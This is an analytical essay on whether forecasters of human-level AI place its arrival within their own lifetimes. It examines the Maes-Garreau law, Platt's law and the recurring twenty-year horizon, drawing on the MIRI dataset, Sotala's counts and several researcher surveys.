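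If we record answers this way, the question determines the date. Suppose ten people each expect AI in a different decade of this century. If we ask whether it will arrive by 2050, five say yes, and we record five predictions of 2050. If we ask about 2080 instead, eight say yes, and we record eight predictions of 2080, although nobody has changed their mind.

Some of these errors favour the Maes-Garreau law and others count against it. Leaving out Kapor, or the people who answered "much later" or "never", removes forecasters who may not have expected to live to see AI. But an entry of 70 years puts AI after the expected death of almost any adult, including those in the group who expected it in twenty years and said yes to the only early option. We would need the original answers to work out which effect was larger.

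AI Impacts tried to remove this bias from its version of the dataset, and describes the problem as at least partially resolved. It can correct the record only where someone made a reverse prediction. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. If each of the five gives a date in the middle of the expected decade, the median recorded date is 2025, which is 25 years earlier than the median for all ten, even if the collector follows every rule correctly.

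### People who said never

Armstrong found no predictions in the dataset from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away, while later forecasters were willing to name dates a century or two ahead. He considered this difference partly an artefact. In the early decades, people who doubted that AI would come soon often said it was impossible, which gave him no date to plot. Later sceptics were somewhat more likely to say it would take a century or two, so their predictions began to appear on the graph.

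Recorded horizons could seem to lengthen even if scepticism hasn't grown. Suppose that in both 1970 and 2010, six people in ten expected AI in twenty years and four were very doubtful. If the four in 1970 said "impossible", they gave no date to record, and the mean horizon would be twenty years. If the four in 2010 said "150 years", the mean would be 72. There are also few individual predictions from the early decades, so the absence of long horizons then could be partly chance.

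A survey from the time is better evidence that such opinions existed. Of the 67 computer scientists in the 1972 poll, roughly a third thought human-level intelligence was 20 years away, a third said 50 years, and the rest said longer, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. About 22 of them therefore gave the kind of answer that seems to be missing from the period. Armstrong's rule for groups of experts reduced the whole poll to one entry with the median answer, 50 years. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Sotala worried that this discarded useful data and suggested splitting surveys into individual answers where the source allowed it. This would have had a large effect, because AI Impacts' revised list has only six predictions from before 1980 and the poll had 67 respondents.

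A "never" category would help, but collectors would still have to check what each person was ruling out. In Zorpette and Horgan's 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report, the computer designer Jeff Hawkins said the Singularity would never happen if it meant a runaway growth in intelligence. But he also said that we would build machines more intelligent than humans, and that this might happen quickly, so it would be a serious mistake to record him as thinking that human-level AI will never arrive. Other contributors were easier to classify. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the Singularity would come in the next couple of centuries, which gives a maxIY for that event of about 2208. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, thought it unlikely "at least for a long time", which gives neither a date nor a limit.

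### The error about experts

The 2012 paper's split of the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts was also a recording error. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that the two groups gave nearly identical time horizons. For instance, 34% of the supposed experts and 39% of the others put AI 16 to 25 years away. They took this as a strong hint that both groups reached their estimates by similar psychological procedures, and as a sign that expertise added nothing.

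Four years later Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained what had gone wrong in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016). The spreadsheet had no column that divided people into experts and non-experts. It did have a set of labels for how each person had reached the prediction:

- outside view, which means reasoning from a class of similar cases
- causal model
- non-causal model, such as the extrapolation of a trend
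- philosophical argument
- expert authority
- non-expert authority
- restatement
- unclear

Someone had apparently read the column for "expert authority" as if it meant "is an expert".

The difference matters because the label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Experts who used a model or an argument did not get the label, so the paper counted them as non-experts. Its comparison therefore put experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who deferred to experts in one group, and experts who gave reasons and most other non-experts in the other.

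Grace had several reasons to think this was the mistake. No other column could plausibly have recorded expertise. Exactly 62 entries were labeled "expert authority" and the other 33 were not, which matches the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Sotala also suggested that this must have happened, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

The labels matched expertise poorly. Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared both as an expert and as a non-expert. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts, while Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were among the experts.

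Mixing two groups this way hides differences between them. Let p be the share of real experts in the group called experts, and q their share in the other group. If real experts and non-experts differ by d, and the misplaced people are typical of their kind, the comparison will show a difference of only (p − q) × d. Grace counted about ten obviously dubious entries. If there were no others, and five were in each group, p would be 57 ÷ 62, or 92%, and q would be 5 ÷ 33, or 15%. The comparison would show about three-quarters of any real difference, and the paper's conclusion might be roughly right. But Grace considered another 30 entries dubious for other reasons, and she had not checked everyone's expertise. She concluded that we could learn little about experts from the result.

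The paper had instead accidentally compared predictions that had the "expert authority" label with predictions that didn't, and these did look alike. Grace didn't find this very surprising, because whether people mention their reasons on a particular occasion may be fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

Armstrong supplied a new analysis for Grace's article, using the four groups into which AI Impacts had sorted people by their research areas and activities.

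| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He concluded that AGI researchers were optimistic and fairly similar to futurists, and that the "others" were pessimistic. Every group except the "others" still predicted 10 to 25 years more often than other time ranges.

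Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. His percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% in the last group is probably one person. If 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten even if the two groups thought alike. The new analysis also used AI Impacts' revised list and its minPY dates, which means it changed the predictions and the years as well as the labels. So we can't say how much of the contrast with the 2012 result comes from correcting the labels.

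A cleaner test would keep the original 95 predictions and Armstrong's original years, and change only who counts as an expert. Grace thought this looked straightforward and delayed her article in the hope of doing it, but she eventually published without it so that people would stop relying on the mistaken finding.

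## Do the data show that predictors place AI within their own lifetimes?

The mix-up over experts did not affect the same paper's test of the Maes-Garreau law, because Armstrong and Sotala based the test on forecasters' ages, not their expertise. According to Sotala's figures, slightly fewer than half of the predictions put AI within the forecaster's expected lifetime, and only a few put it near the end of that lifetime.

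### Sotala's counts

Armstrong guessed in his blog post that most forecasters expected AI to arrive before they died. He first published the post without properly testing this, because the forecasters' ages were in a file he had not looked at. Sotala then counted the predictions and gave the results in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*.

Sotala assumed that everyone dies at 80 and checked whether each predicted date came before then. He could do this for 65 predictions, either because he knew the person's age or because the date was so distant that the person would obviously be dead. The predicted date fell within the predictor's lifetime in 31 cases (48%) and after it in 34. Some people had made several predictions, so he repeated the count using only each person's earliest one. Of those 46 predictions, 19 (41%) fell within the predictor's lifetime.

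Under Kelly's law, most predictions should fall within the predictor's lifetime, but neither count shows a majority. In the first count, two more predictions within the lifetime would have produced one. But people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date, so the share who expect it within their lifetimes is probably lower among everyone with an opinion.

Another reader pointed out that the law is mainly about dates close to the end of the predictor's life, and asked how many predictions gave such dates. Sotala replied with a list of 37 lifetime gaps, one per person, which the table sorts into eleven-year bands.

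| Lifetime gap in years | People |
|---|---|
| −49 to −39 | 3 |
| −38 to −28 | 1 |
| −27 to −17 | 4 |
| −16 to −6 | 7 |
| −5 to +5 | 6 |
| +6 to +16 | 4 |
| +17 to +27 | 2 |
| +28 to +38 | 2 |
| above +38 | 8 |

The median gap is +2 years, so the typical forecaster expected AI about two years after his own death. But the gaps range from −41 to +184 years. Six of the 37 (16%) are within five years of zero, 14 (38%) are within ten, and 18 are at least twenty years from zero. This spread counts against Maes's claim, even though the median is close to zero.

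In their paper later that year, Armstrong and Sotala used 55 predictions and found that 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They do not explain why these numbers differ from those in the comments, but most of the difference can be worked out. Nine of the 46 people are missing from the list of 37. Most of them probably had no recorded age, so Sotala could say that they would be dead by the predicted date but not for how long. Removing nine predictions from the original 65 leaves 56, one more than the paper used, so the paper probably included the repeat predictions that Sotala had dropped.

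If so, the repeats raised the percentage. The paper had 18 more predictions than the list, and six of those 18 were within five years of zero, or one in three, compared with one in six on the list. Sotala had left repeats out of the list because they would give very few people too much influence. I. J. Good, born in 1916, shows how much the choice of prediction can matter. His 1959 estimate of about twenty years gives a gap of −17, but his 1970 estimate of about 1994 gives −2, which fits Maes's pattern almost perfectly.

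### Why a gap near zero is weak evidence

Suppose a forecaster's age is *a*, the horizon is *h*, and the assumed lifespan is *L*. The predicted year is the current year plus *h*, and the expected year of death is the current year plus *L* − *a*. Subtracting one from the other gives

lifetime gap = *a* + *h* − *L*

With a lifespan of 80, a fifty-year-old who predicts AI in thirty years has a gap of zero, as does a sixty-year-old who predicts it in twenty. These ages and horizons are common, so a collection of such predictions will have many gaps near zero, even if none of the predictors has thought about death. This may also explain the very weak tendency Armstrong noticed for fifty-year-olds to predict AI just within their lifetimes. More than a third of the predictions had horizons of about 15 to 25 years, which give a fifty-year-old gaps of −15 to −5 years.

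A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is a good example of such a coincidence. Its respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The median respondent was six years into a career. If that person had started a PhD at 24, they would have been 30 in 2016 and 75 when HLMI arrived, for a gap of −5. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a horizon of 30 years, and those from North America gave 74. For a 30-year-old, these horizons imply gaps of −20 and +24. The overall result falls near the end of a lifetime because it averages groups that disagree, and neither of these two groups follows Maes's pattern.

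We should compare the real gaps with those we would see if forecasters ignored their ages. To do this, we can keep the actual ages and horizons but pair them at random, calculate the gaps, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real gaps cluster around zero more closely than the gaps in nearly all of the shuffled sets, age and horizon are connected in the way the law requires.

Three imaginary forecasters, aged 30, 50 and 70, predict AI in 50, 30 and 10 years respectively, so all three gaps are zero. If the youngest and oldest swap horizons, the gaps become −40, 0 and +40, but the average is still zero. The average gap depends only on the average age and the average horizon, so it is zero in all six possible pairings, although only one pairing makes every gap zero. An average near zero is therefore not evidence for or against the law, which has to be tested by how closely the gaps cluster.

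A reader of *AI timeline predictions* asked what share of predicted dates would fall within the predictor's lifetime if ages and predictions were paired at random. Sotala thought the real data looked roughly like random pairing, but he judged this by eye from the list and two scatterplots. Neither the post nor the later paper reports the result of shuffling the ages and predictions. The 37 gaps can't be used for this because each already combines an age with a horizon, but anyone with the original spreadsheet could do the shuffle in a few minutes.

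The list does allow a cruder check. If forecasters tended to predict AI near the end of their own lives, the band around zero should contain more people than the bands next to it. It contains six, while the band just before it contains seven. The gaps form a broad hump just before death and a long tail after it, rather than the even distribution Sotala described. This is about what ordinary ages and forecast horizons would produce.

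The published plot is less helpful because it leaves out the cases that most clearly contradict the law. Armstrong and Sotala plotted each gap against the forecaster's age, but showed only predictions within thirty years of the expected death. The same cut would remove 12 of Sotala's 37 gaps. It excludes, for example, a thirty-year-old who expects AI in ten years (a gap of −40) and a seventy-year-old who expects it in fifty (a gap of +40). Without people like these, the remaining young forecasters tend to have longer horizons than the old ones, so the plot would show some of the pattern the law predicts even if age had no effect.

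### Does the horizon shrink with age?

In the strict version of the law, people predict that AI will arrive shortly before they die, so the horizon should fall by one year for each year of age. If forecasters ignore their ages, the horizon should not change with age.

AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 in the MIRI dataset, almost exactly what we would expect if age made no difference. One of Sotala's scatterplots also suggests this. It showed that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, which would be odd if everyone placed it at the end of their own life, but makes sense if people of all ages think AI is about the same number of years away, since the young have longer to live.

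However, the correlation is less decisive than it looks. AI Impacts does not say how many predictions it used. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.3 in either direction with 40 predictions, and about 0.25 even with all 65. These intervals also assume a random sample, which the MIRI dataset is not.

An interval that wide is consistent with many forecasters following the law. Suppose that half follow the strict law, the other half ignore their ages, and both halves have the same mix of ages. The horizon would then fall by an average of half a year for each additional year of age. The correlation equals this slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the ages and divided by that of the horizons. If these are 15 and 40 years, which would fit the spread of Sotala's gaps, the correlation would be only −0.19. With a true correlation that weak, the data could easily show −0.017 by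 chance.

Sotala's list is much stronger evidence against this possibility. If half of the forecasters had followed the strict law, about 18 of the 37 gaps should have been close to zero, but only six were within five years of zero. At most a sixth of the people on the list could have followed the law that closely, and some of those six probably fall within five years by coincidence.

The correlation is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose 40 forecasters have an average age of 50 (standard deviation 15) and an average horizon of 30 years (standard deviation 25), with no correlation between the two. Adding one thirty-year-old who expects AI in 200 years would change the correlation from zero to about −0.15. If the extra person were seventy, it would change to about +0.15. The MIRI dataset contains predictions like this, since a gap of +184 requires a horizon of at least 184 years. A rank correlation,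 which uses only the order of the ages and horizons, would have been safer.

AI Impacts acknowledges that some other effect could be hiding the law. People at the Singularity Institute had looked for a link between predictors' ages and their predictions before the MIRI dataset existed. In about 2009, one of their associates reported on LessWrong that the young did not seem to predict a later Singularity than the old. According to the associate, many people hurt by the collapse of the 1980s AI boom had moved their dates further into the future. Others who remembered it avoided making predictions because they feared that raising expectations again would harm the field. The associate added that young people working on AGI had chosen the subject partly because they thought it could succeed within decades.

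All this would make older forecasters give longer horizons, whereas the law would make them give shorter ones. The two effects might cancel out and leave almost no correlation between age and horizon. We can't rule this out by comparing people of different ages at one time, so it would be better to follow the same people as they get older. Under the strict law, a forecaster's predicted date should stay the same throughout their life, because their expected year of death hardly changes.

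*Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted researchers who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them individually. Between 2016 and 2019, their collective date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This is not what the strict law predicts, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for or against the law.

### How long do forecasters expect to live?

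Sotala's results depend on his assumption that people die at 80. He treated anyone already older than that as if they would die in the year of their prediction, which underestimates how long they had left to live.

Changing the assumed lifespan has a much larger effect. The next table shifts all 37 gaps by the same number of years, which is slightly wrong for the oldest forecasters but accurate enough to show the effect.

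| Assumed age at death | AI arrives no later than death | AI arrives within five years of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11 (30%) | 8 (22%) |
| 80 | 18 (49%) | 6 (16%) |
| 90 | 23 (62%) | 3 (8%) |
| 100 | 27 (73%) | 3 (8%) |

Kelly's version of the law, that most predicted dates fall within the predictor's lifetime, holds if we assume the forecasters die at 90 or 100, but not at 70 or 80. An actuarial table would support an age of about 80 for most of them, so I would give little weight to the rows for 90 and 100. The strict version does badly at every assumed age of death. Even at 70, the age Maes used, fewer than a quarter of the dates fall within five years of death.

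Actuarial tables may not reflect how long a forecaster expects to live. Someone who thinks medicine will soon keep people alive to 120 can predict AI for 2100 and still hope to see it. A date beyond a forecaster's actuarial life expectancy may therefore fall within the lifetime he expects, and nobody can tell without asking him.

In the 2011 survey of LessWrong readers, the answer depends on how "lifetime" is defined. The 1,090 respondents had a median age of 25, and their median date for the Singularity was 2080. An actuarial table gave a 25-year-old about 52 more years of life, until 2063, so the median date was 17 years after the typical respondent could expect to die. Some readers objected that "lifetime" should mean the longest life a person might reasonably hope for, such as 95 years. On that definition, the typical respondent could live until 2081, one year after the median date.

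These readers also put the chance that someone already alive would reach the age of 1,000 at 23.6%. They were not estimating their own chances, but the answer suggests that many of them would have expected to live past 2063. However, if we set the limit by forecasters' hopes for life extension, the law becomes very hard to refute, because optimism about technology leads people to expect both an early Singularity and a long life.

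### What surveys show about age

Surveys are better for testing whether age affects predictions, because they have more respondents and don't depend on who chose to make a public prediction. Most surveys of AI researchers don't publish ages, but several record how long respondents have worked in the field.

| Survey | Measure of age or experience | Did older or more experienced people give a different date? |
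|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | years since starting a PhD | slightly later, not significant |
| AI researchers, 2019 | years since first degree | slightly earlier, not significant |
| AI researchers, 2022 | years in research area | slightly later, almost no correlation |
| AI researchers, 2023 | time in field | no significant difference |
| Swedish public, 2024 | year of birth | earlier, just short of significance |

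Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the 2016 survey responses that controlled for gender, citations, region and question framing. Researchers with one standard deviation more seniority gave horizons about 10% longer, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% shorter to 42% longer. The respondents had been in the field for an average of only 8.6 years, so the sample may have included too few older people to reveal a moderate effect.

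The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* had 289 forecasts and used years since a person's first degree in place of age. It found no significant effect either, whether or not the regression included respondents' work and opinions. *Forecasting AI Progress* cautions that its regressions may have had too many variables for the sample size.

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI, but not their ages. A reader who plotted the answers against the HLMI dates found little or no correlation, and any correlation was in the opposite direction to the one the law predicts. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, many more than in 2022, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) again reports no significant effect of time in the field.

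If AI researchers placed HLMI near the ends of their own lives, the horizon in these surveys would stay about the same as long as the respondents' ages did. Instead, it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues describe the last change as a 13-year shift in the median date. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but respondents from the two conferences used in 2022 gave much the same answers as everyone else. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were not 14 years older than those surveyed in 2022, so something other than life expectancy must have changed their predictions.

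The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) has the best data on age, because the researchers knew each respondent's year of birth and the respondents were between 18 and 85. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 replied. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. One was machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, which is close to human-level AI.

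Older people gave earlier dates for all six developments, but the correlations were weak:

| Development | Correlation between age and expected time |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence beyond human control | −0.19 |
| Major increase in unemployment | −0.13 |
| Machines do all jobs as well as humans | −0.12 |
| Major deterioration of democracy | −0.07 |
| Major medical breakthroughs | −0.07 |
| Major improvement in living standards | −0.04 |

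Only the first two were statistically significant, but there may well still be a small tendency for older people to expect human-level AI sooner. Only about 266 people expected machines to do all jobs and gave a date, and with that number a correlation of −0.12 is almost significant.

Under the strict law, people expect human-level AI near the end of their own lives. Respondents under sixty who expected this should have chosen the survey's last option, "more than 20 years". Only about 19% of those who expected human-level AI at all did so, although roughly a third of all respondents were under 45. The 19% would have to be much larger to support the strict law. Most of those who expected human-level AI put it within 20 years, which is within the lifetime of anyone but the old.

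Some 72% of the Swedish respondents thought machines would never do all jobs as well as humans. Most of the minority who gave a date expected to live to see it happen. The MIRI dataset could not include people who answered "never", so its figure of just under half is probably too high for people in general.

The law concerns favourable predictions, but the significant correlations in Sweden are for mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence, which hardly anyone hopes to live to see. Kelly's alternative explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, fits this result better. But older respondents also rated their knowledge of AI lower, and people with less knowledge expected uncontrollable superintelligence sooner. Adjusting for knowledge would weaken the correlation from −0.19 to about −0.15, so knowledge may explain part of the effect but probably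 not all of it.

### Could the law still hold for uploading or the Singularity?

AI Impacts reasonably replies that the law may apply only to technologies that could save the forecaster's life. If so, Maes's observation about uploading could be correct even though the law fails in the MIRI dataset.

This reply fits some forecasters better than others. A researcher who thinks of human-level AI as a machine that can do office work has no personal reason to want it before he dies. But on Kelly's account, Maes's colleagues expected AI to lead straight to uploading, and many of the futurists in the MIRI dataset had similar hopes. They hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from death, so the motive should have affected at least part of the dataset.

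Nobody appears to have tested the law properly. A proper test would require asking the same people when they expect human-level AI, the Singularity and uploading, and comparing each date with their age and how long they expect to live. The evidence so far is rough, and most of it does not favour the law.

Assuming a lifespan of 100 years, about half of the Singularity dates in Kelly's chart fell within the predictor's lifetime, compared with 73% of Sotala's dates for human-level AI. If the wish to avoid death were the main influence on these predictions, we would expect a larger share of the Singularity dates to fall within the predictor's lifetime. However, the two collections contain different people from different periods, and Kelly's dates may not be reliable.

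The associate of the Singularity Institute who reported on age in about 2009 knew the work of several people on Kelly's list and thought their entries badly misleading. The list gave 2004 for Nick Bostrom, who had spread his estimate across the twenty-first century and beyond. It gave 2070 for Marvin Minsky, who had also said that AI was most likely between 5 and 500 years away. It gave 2005 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose range was 2005 to 2020. The list also left out well-known people who expected superintelligent AI long after their own deaths, perhaps because they did not call it the Singularity.

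Correcting these entries would not always weaken the evidence for the law, since Yudkowsky's later date also fell well within his expected lifetime. But an estimate like Minsky's includes dates both before and after almost anyone's death, and adding the missing people would lower the share of predicted dates that fall within the predictor's lifetime.

The LessWrong survey is more useful because it asked about the Singularity, and its respondents had strong reasons to hope for an early date. Half of those who answered gave 2080 or later, and actuarial tables suggest that few of them could have expected to live that long. Unless the respondents were counting on life extension, this is strong evidence against a general tendency to predict the Singularity within one's own lifetime. The survey also recorded ages, so the data could be used to check whether older respondents gave earlier dates.

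### Do people who expect good outcomes expect them sooner?

AI Impacts regards the law as one example of a broader idea, that wishful thinking influences predictions about AI. It proposed comparing the dates predicted by optimists and pessimists, which would test this idea without using the predictors' ages.

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* provides this test. Respondents gave the probability of five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The researchers scored these from +2 to −2, calculated an expected value for each person, and included it in a regression to predict that person's date for HLMI. Optimists gave slightly earlier dates, but the effect was less than a quarter of its standard error, so there was no real sign of a relationship. The only significant predictor was how the researchers had framed the question about dates.

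This suggests that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence AI researchers in general, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate influence. Wishful thinking could also be hard to detect if some pessimists have their own reasons to expect AI early. For example, someone who thinks AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it may be pessimistic because he expects it soon.

The Swedish results are also hard to explain by wishful thinking. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that about 41% of respondents expected a major increase in unemployment and about 40% expected a major improvement in living standards. Of those who expected higher unemployment, 68% thought it would come within ten years, compared with 50% of those who expected better living standards. Wishful thinking alone would have led people to expect the better living standards sooner. However, unemployment might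 really come first, so the respondents' expectations may have been reasonable.

Neither survey tests the motive that Maes had in mind. A researcher can believe that HLMI will be extremely good for humanity in the long run without expecting to benefit personally, or fear for humanity while hoping that AI will cure his own illness first. To find out whether such hopes affect the dates people predict, a survey would have to ask them whether they expect AI to prolong their own lives.

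## Why did so many predictions fall fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, and do they still?

Armstrong and Sotala tested both the Maes-Garreau law and a rival idea, that forecasters of any age put AI about 15 to 25 years away. They found more support for the rival idea. They reported a horizon of 16 to 25 years for 21 of the 62 predictions in one group and 13 of the 33 in the other, which makes 34 of 95 (36%) overall. These were the mislabelled groups of experts and non-experts, but the labels don't affect the total.

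The share of predictions that fall fifteen to twenty-five years ahead is larger than we would expect if predictions became steadily less common with distance. With a median horizon of 30 years, as in AI Impacts' revised list, a steady decline would put about 15% of predictions in that range. But we should expect some clustering, because people who look at the same evidence should roughly agree. Armstrong and Sotala called their result weak evidence that forecasters prefer this range.

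Armstrong and Sotala claim that the range stays the same as the years pass. Their evidence was a set of 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. The horizons of these predictions looked much like those of the others. However, any list of failures favours short horizons, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. A prediction from 1990 that had failed by 2012 could have a horizon of at most 22 years.

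In its full revised dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and how many years ahead it placed AI. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between those who wrote before 2000 and those who wrote later. The median predicted date moved from 2024 in the earlier group to 2042 in the later one, as we would expect if forecasters always placed AI about the same number of years away.

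AI Impacts cautions that people made most of the predictions within twenty years of one another, so similar horizons are not surprising. The correlation between prediction date and horizon is also a poor test because a few very distant dates make the horizons vary so much. If the prediction dates had a standard deviation of 10 years and the horizons one of 100, the correlation would be only −0.1 even if forecasters as a group never moved the dates they forecast. With about 60 predictions, the 95% interval around 0.13 runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.37, which includes −0.1.

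### A constant horizon and a fixed date

The forecaster born in 1960 can expect to die in 2040, assuming a lifespan of 80. The table shows the dates he would predict if asked in 2005, 2015 and 2025, first if he always says "in twenty years" and then if he always says "2045".

| Year asked | "In twenty years": date | Lifetime gap | "2045": horizon | Lifetime gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2025 | −15 | 40 | +5 |
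| 2015 | 2035 | −5 | 30 | +5 |
| 2025 | 2045 | +5 | 20 | +5 |

The forecaster gives the same date in 2025 either way, so we can't tell from a single prediction which habit he has. If he always puts AI the same number of years ahead, he expects to live to see it when he is young but not when he is old, whereas if he keeps to a fixed date, his lifetime gap never changes. The strict version of the Maes-Garreau law requires a fixed date, so a constant horizon is evidence against it.

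Some forecasters keep the same date as it approaches, while others move theirs later. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029, and he confirmed the date in March 2024, according to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, so his horizon shrank from thirty years to five. He was born in 1948, so his gap has been +1 throughout, which happens to fit Maes's pattern almost exactly. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure", according to the list compiled by jessicata.

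### Why twenty years?

Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that twenty years is a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to get attention but far enough away that several breakthroughs nobody can yet describe might have happened. He adds that twenty years may be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage to the forecaster's reputation if the prediction is wrong. *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces the passage. Armstrong and Sotala describe a similar motive for researchers, who get credit for working on something relevant without any risk of being proved wrong while still employed.

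Bostrom attributes the pattern partly to how technologies develop, not only to forecasters' self-interest. He points out that a technology which will have a big impact within ten years is usually already in limited use, and that one less than fifteen years away probably exists as a laboratory prototype. A forecaster in 1995 who saw no prototype of human-level AI could therefore reasonably have ruled out the next fifteen years.

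The career explanation can be tested with forecasters' ages. If people retire at 65, a forecaster who wants to be retired by the predicted date needs a horizon of at least 35 years at age 30, 20 years at 45, and 5 years at 60. If forecasters chose the earliest safe date, older people would therefore give shorter horizons. They would also do so under the strict Maes-Garreau law, which concerns death rather than retirement. The near-zero correlation between age and horizon in the MIRI dataset supports neither idea. The desire for attention is harder to test this way because it could lead people of every age to say twenty years.

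In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Katja Grace asked what date a completely self-interested forecaster would choose, and whether it would really be twenty years away. She worried that people think up incentives to explain whatever dates forecasters give. One reply compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, many of whom explicitly consider how a forecast will affect their own standing. The commenter had never seen an explicit economic forecast beyond ten years, and five counted as long-term. Being wrong rarely hurts these economists, who can draw attention to the forecasts that came true. The same incentives can evidently lead to five years or to twenty, so they don't explain why AI forecasters preferred twenty.

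Forecasters may also have copied one another. Convergence Analysis notes that forecasts from different groups may agree because people have heard each other's opinions, and that it is extremely difficult to tell which forecasts are independent. Repeating the phrase "about twenty years" would keep the horizon constant, whereas repeating a fixed date, such as Kurzweil's 2029, would shorten it each year. We could look for copying by checking whether dates cluster more tightly among people who belonged to the same mailing lists, and whether the clustering began after a famous forecast.

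A preference for round numbers would produce a different pattern. People who think in round horizons will say 20 or 25 years, but rarely 17 or 22. Others may prefer a round date such as 2030, and everyone who chose 2030 between 2005 and 2014 had a horizon of 16 to 25 years. That choice could account for a good part of the cluster, because 2030 was the median date in the original dataset and many of its predictions come from those years. If so, that part of the cluster would have disappeared once 2030 was less than sixteen years away.

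Armstrong's midpoint rule may have added to the cluster too, because it could turn "within forty years" into a horizon of twenty.

A forecaster can also honestly keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Suppose he thinks AI depends on an insight that has a 3.4% chance of coming each year, and so a 50% chance of coming within twenty years. If twenty years pass without it and he still thinks the annual chance is 3.4%, he will again say twenty years, without any mistake in his reasoning. He would expect forecasts like his to be too early half the time.

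But twenty years without success should make a forecaster wonder whether the problem is harder than he thought. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to account for this. If we start with no idea of the annual chance of success and then see *n* years of failure, the rule gives a 50% chance of success within the next *n* + 1 years. Counting from the field's founding in 1956, that is 21 years in 1976 and 57 years in 2012. A forecaster who learned only from past failure would therefore have given longer and longer horizons. To keep saying "twenty years", he would have had to see enough progress to offset the failures. Sarma and colleagues describe a more elaborate model by Tom Davidson, which puts AGI around the middle of the century under its basic assumptions. It can give dates as early as the 2030s when it accounts for the rapid growth of computing in AI research.

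Finally, the median prediction in a collection can stay the same number of years ahead even if no individual's does. Suppose many people each pick one date for AI and never change it. Their dates are spread evenly between 1980 and 2100, and they speak publicly only when their date is 10 to 30 years away, because that is when the subject seems both exciting and uncertain. Someone collecting predictions in 1980 will find dates from 1990 to 2010, and someone collecting them in 2010 will find dates from 2020 to 2040. The median is twenty years ahead both times, although nobody has changed their mind. To distinguish this from a real habit of saying "twenty years", we would need repeated predictions from the same people.

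All of these explanations could be partly true, and the MIRI dataset is too small to show how much each contributes. The age data are weak evidence against the career explanation. Of the others, the popularity of 2030 seems the most promising, since it requires only that forecasters like round dates.

### Platt's law and the moving horizon

Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* contains an early version of the complaint that AI is always predicted to be the same number of years away. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, then noted Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In response, Vinge gave fixed limits of 2005 and 2030 for its arrival so that nobody could accuse him of "relative-time ambiguity".

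The remark later became known as Platt's law, which states that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, used it against a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the brain and evolution, and then projected when developers could afford it. Her 2020 report gave a median of about 2050, thirty years away.

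A commenter in the thread *I feel like a big crux is whether Platt's Law is true* explains why this might matter. Cotra's model had many adjustable assumptions, so it could have produced a wide range of dates. If forecasters keep arriving at thirty years whatever method they use, perhaps their intuitions determine the answer and they only use the model to justify it. Convergence Analysis reports that even with much slower growth in investment and slower improvement in algorithms, four of the model's six biological comparisons gave medians between 2030 and 2070. That range is fairly narrow for such a difficult question, but it still left forecasters room to choose a horizon of ten to fifty years by intuition.

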